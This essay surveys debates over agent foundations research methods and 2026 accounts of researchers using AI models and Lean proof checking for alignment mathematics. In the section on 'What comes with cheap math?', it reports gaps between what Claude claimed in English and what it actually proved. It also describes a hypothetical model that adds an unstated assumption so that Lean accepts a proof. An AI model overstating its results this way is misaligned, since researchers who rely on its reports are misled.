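Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, tried to explain why he never runs experiments. He spends his time reading mathematics, pacing around thinking, and trying to state and prove theorems. Scientists usually see something happen and look for the laws behind it. With AI, he argues, we already know many of the underlying laws, such as the mathematics of computation and the rules by which networks learn, but we don't know how very capable systems built on them will behave. He can't experiment on those systems because they don't exist, and they would be dangerous if they did.

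Altair takes the theory of computation as his model. In a 1936 paper, Alan Turing defined what a machine can compute, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer. Altair doubts that Turing settled any of the paper's questions by experiment. Altair concedes that Archimedes couldn't have done the same, because people need some experience with calculating procedures before the right concepts occur to them. But he thinks today's researchers already have enough experience with agents, including themselves.

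The longest comment on the post, from a now-anonymous account, disputes nearly every step of this argument. The commenter says Altair's comparison suffers from a selection effect, because people remember the few pieces of pure mathematics that later described the world and forget the many that never did. Computation may be unusual in having such a neat definition, and nobody knows whether agency is like that. The commenter adds that researchers already have agents to study: humans, who are partly agents and partly not, and existing AI models, which are easy to test. If a theory explains nothing about either, the commenter sees little reason to trust it about the first dangerous AI, which will probably be just as messy.

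A reader named aysja replied that thought alone had produced many basic scientific concepts, including Einstein's account of simultaneity and Turing's machines. aysja added that most experiments also yield nothing, yet nobody concludes that experiments are useless. The critic answered that scientists had then tested those ideas, and that Altair seemed to have no way of finding out if he was wrong. Altair thought the critic had misread him. By experiments he had meant things like training a network, not all contact with reality, and he constantly worried about whether his assumptions fitted the world. He said he had nothing to test because he didn't yet have a theory that made strong claims. After more than three years, he thought he might need a few more.

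He had begun in 2022 and said about a year later that he should have something to write up as a paper by the end of his third year. A paper is a lower standard than a theory with strong claims, so his reply doesn't show that he missed this target. But his own work can't yet show that his method succeeds. One reader of his earlier post had asked how anyone would know whether he was making real progress. Another worried that demands for quick feedback would push people towards easy questions, and pointed out that Einstein was puzzling over light at 16 but had no theory to publish for about ten years.

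The comparison with Turing has a weakness that neither side mentioned. Agent foundations has several definitions of an agent and no proof that they are equivalent. In the 1930s Alonzo Church, Turing and others defined computation in quite different ways, then proved that their definitions covered exactly the same functions. This gave them strong evidence, without any experiment, that they had found something real. A similar proof about agents would answer much of the critic's objection. The critic would still be right that a sound theorem can be about the wrong thing, as Turner decided his own had been.

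Benson-Tilsen thinks that both mathematics and experiments can distract people from the real subject. Minds are large, complicated and unfamiliar, and he says researchers have to talk about them directly, even if they can't yet do it precisely. In his view, people who discuss only what they can measure or prove are studying what is easy to study and can miss what matters. In the comments, he compared the field to ancient Greeks trying to reach the moon. Most current research corresponds to making better sketches of the moon with the naked eye. Experiments like Turner's cheese vector correspond to mixing substances at random, which might eventually lead someone to rocket fuel. Agent foundations corresponds to the work of mathematicians who will one day arrive at calculus, which the Greeks would need but would take a very long time to develop.

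He believes a better approach exists but says that neither he nor anyone he knows of has found it, which makes his criticism hard to act on. Gillen found that a problem felt small until he wrote down a tiny version of it, which suggests that talking about whole minds could hide difficulties as well as reveal them. Benson-Tilsen has advised about ten people to take a job and spend five hours a week thinking about the alignment problem from scratch. This may have worked for a few people who ended up at MIRI, including himself, but he doesn't know whether it has worked for anyone else.

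### Working with AI models

Wentworth warned in 2022 against leaving the hard parts to a future AI. By 2026, conceptual researchers could test which of those parts current models could handle. An earlier post, *LLMs for Alignment Research*, reported that chatting with models about safety research didn't feel fruitful, and proposed connecting them to proof-checking software. *What comes with cheap math?* describes what happened when a researcher did this in 2026.

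The writer and a collaborator, Anson Berns, spent two months studying when a person would be justified in trusting an AI, modelling each as a separate logical inductor. They started from a philosophical account of deference in which an adviser is trustworthy, roughly, if for any decision you expect to do at least as well by letting the adviser choose for you. They asked Claude to translate known results into the new setting and to write the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

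The writer felt that Claude Opus 4.8 had passed a tipping point that made it possible to keep making progress. But the writer couldn't confidently say that the work went faster than it would have without AI. Several times, there turned out to be a large gap between what Claude had claimed in English and what it had proved in Lean. The writer hadn't read the Lean proofs, or even the formal statements of the theorems, and expected to find more gaps. After the first burst of results, the writer spent weeks trying to understand them and rewriting them by hand.

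Suppose a researcher asks a model to prove that a person should trust a certain AI adviser. The model can't prove it, so it adds the assumption that the adviser's forecasts are always at least as accurate as the person's. Lean accepts the proof because the conclusion follows, but the researcher wanted to know when that assumption holds. Lean can't detect this problem or check whether logical inductors are a good model of people. The writer notes that their inductors take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which many in the field consider a mistake.

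The writer also concluded that an impressive mathematical model is now much weaker evidence that its author thought hard about the subject. The mathematics alone used to take a long time, but now anyone can produce such a model quickly. The reviewers who judged MIRI's papers in 2016 could at least assume that someone had worked hard on every line.

A colleague of David Lorell's was less impressed in *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*. As of March 2026, Lorell was trying to hand something to a model at least once a day. The models worked best as an improved search engine, finding known facts relevant to the problem. Sometimes they could combine a few of these facts to complete a technical proof. For anything new, they were "almost always useless", because they put together relevant-sounding words that made no sense. Asked later about newer models, including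 Anthropic's Fable, the colleague said these were definitely better at what the older models had already done fairly well, and that the pair were still testing them on the rest. AI had by then greatly sped up their programming, which makes it quicker to test an idea on a small case.

Mathematicians report something similar. Hofer (2026), in *The Mathematician Leads*, finds that a model may excel when the framework is already visible but go wrong while the problem and the relevant concepts are still changing. He spent about two years outlining a geometry project before involving AI. He then used the model as a breaker, asking it to check a manuscript for missing assumptions, sign errors, circular reasoning and analogies used in place of arguments. Pixton (2026) thinks this was the first year that AI helped his understanding of mathematics more than it hurt it, though the effect was still small.

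The blogger dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, estimated in late October that AI made him about 50% more productive, although it could often do in minutes what used to take him hours. He still has to think of theorems worth proving, organize them and understand the result. If a piece of work takes 30 hours and AI reduces 11 of those hours to one, the total falls to 20 hours, a 50% gain in productivity. If AI did the same tasks instantly, the total would fall only to 19. He expects much larger gains once people change their routine rather than just automate some of its steps, but he doesn't know what the new routine will look like.

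Proofs now take less effort, so researchers spend more of their time choosing definitions and checking that a theorem means what they intended. Conceptual researchers had always found these the hardest parts, which may be why they report smaller gains from AI than programmers do. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) predicted in March that turning vague worries into precise questions would remain the bottleneck for at least 18 months. Models have improved a great deal since then, and most of these accounts describe outdated ones.

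Working with AI also seems to change what people notice. In *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026), one young mathematician admits missing a few obvious observations because the AI hadn't suggested them. Another finds it hard to tell whether an idea came from the AI or occurred to them while discussing the problem with it. Dunbar's postdoc had similar trouble with his colleagues' ideas. *What comes with cheap math?* is accompanied by the raw chats with Claude and recordings of the weekly discussions, so other people can check who thought of what.
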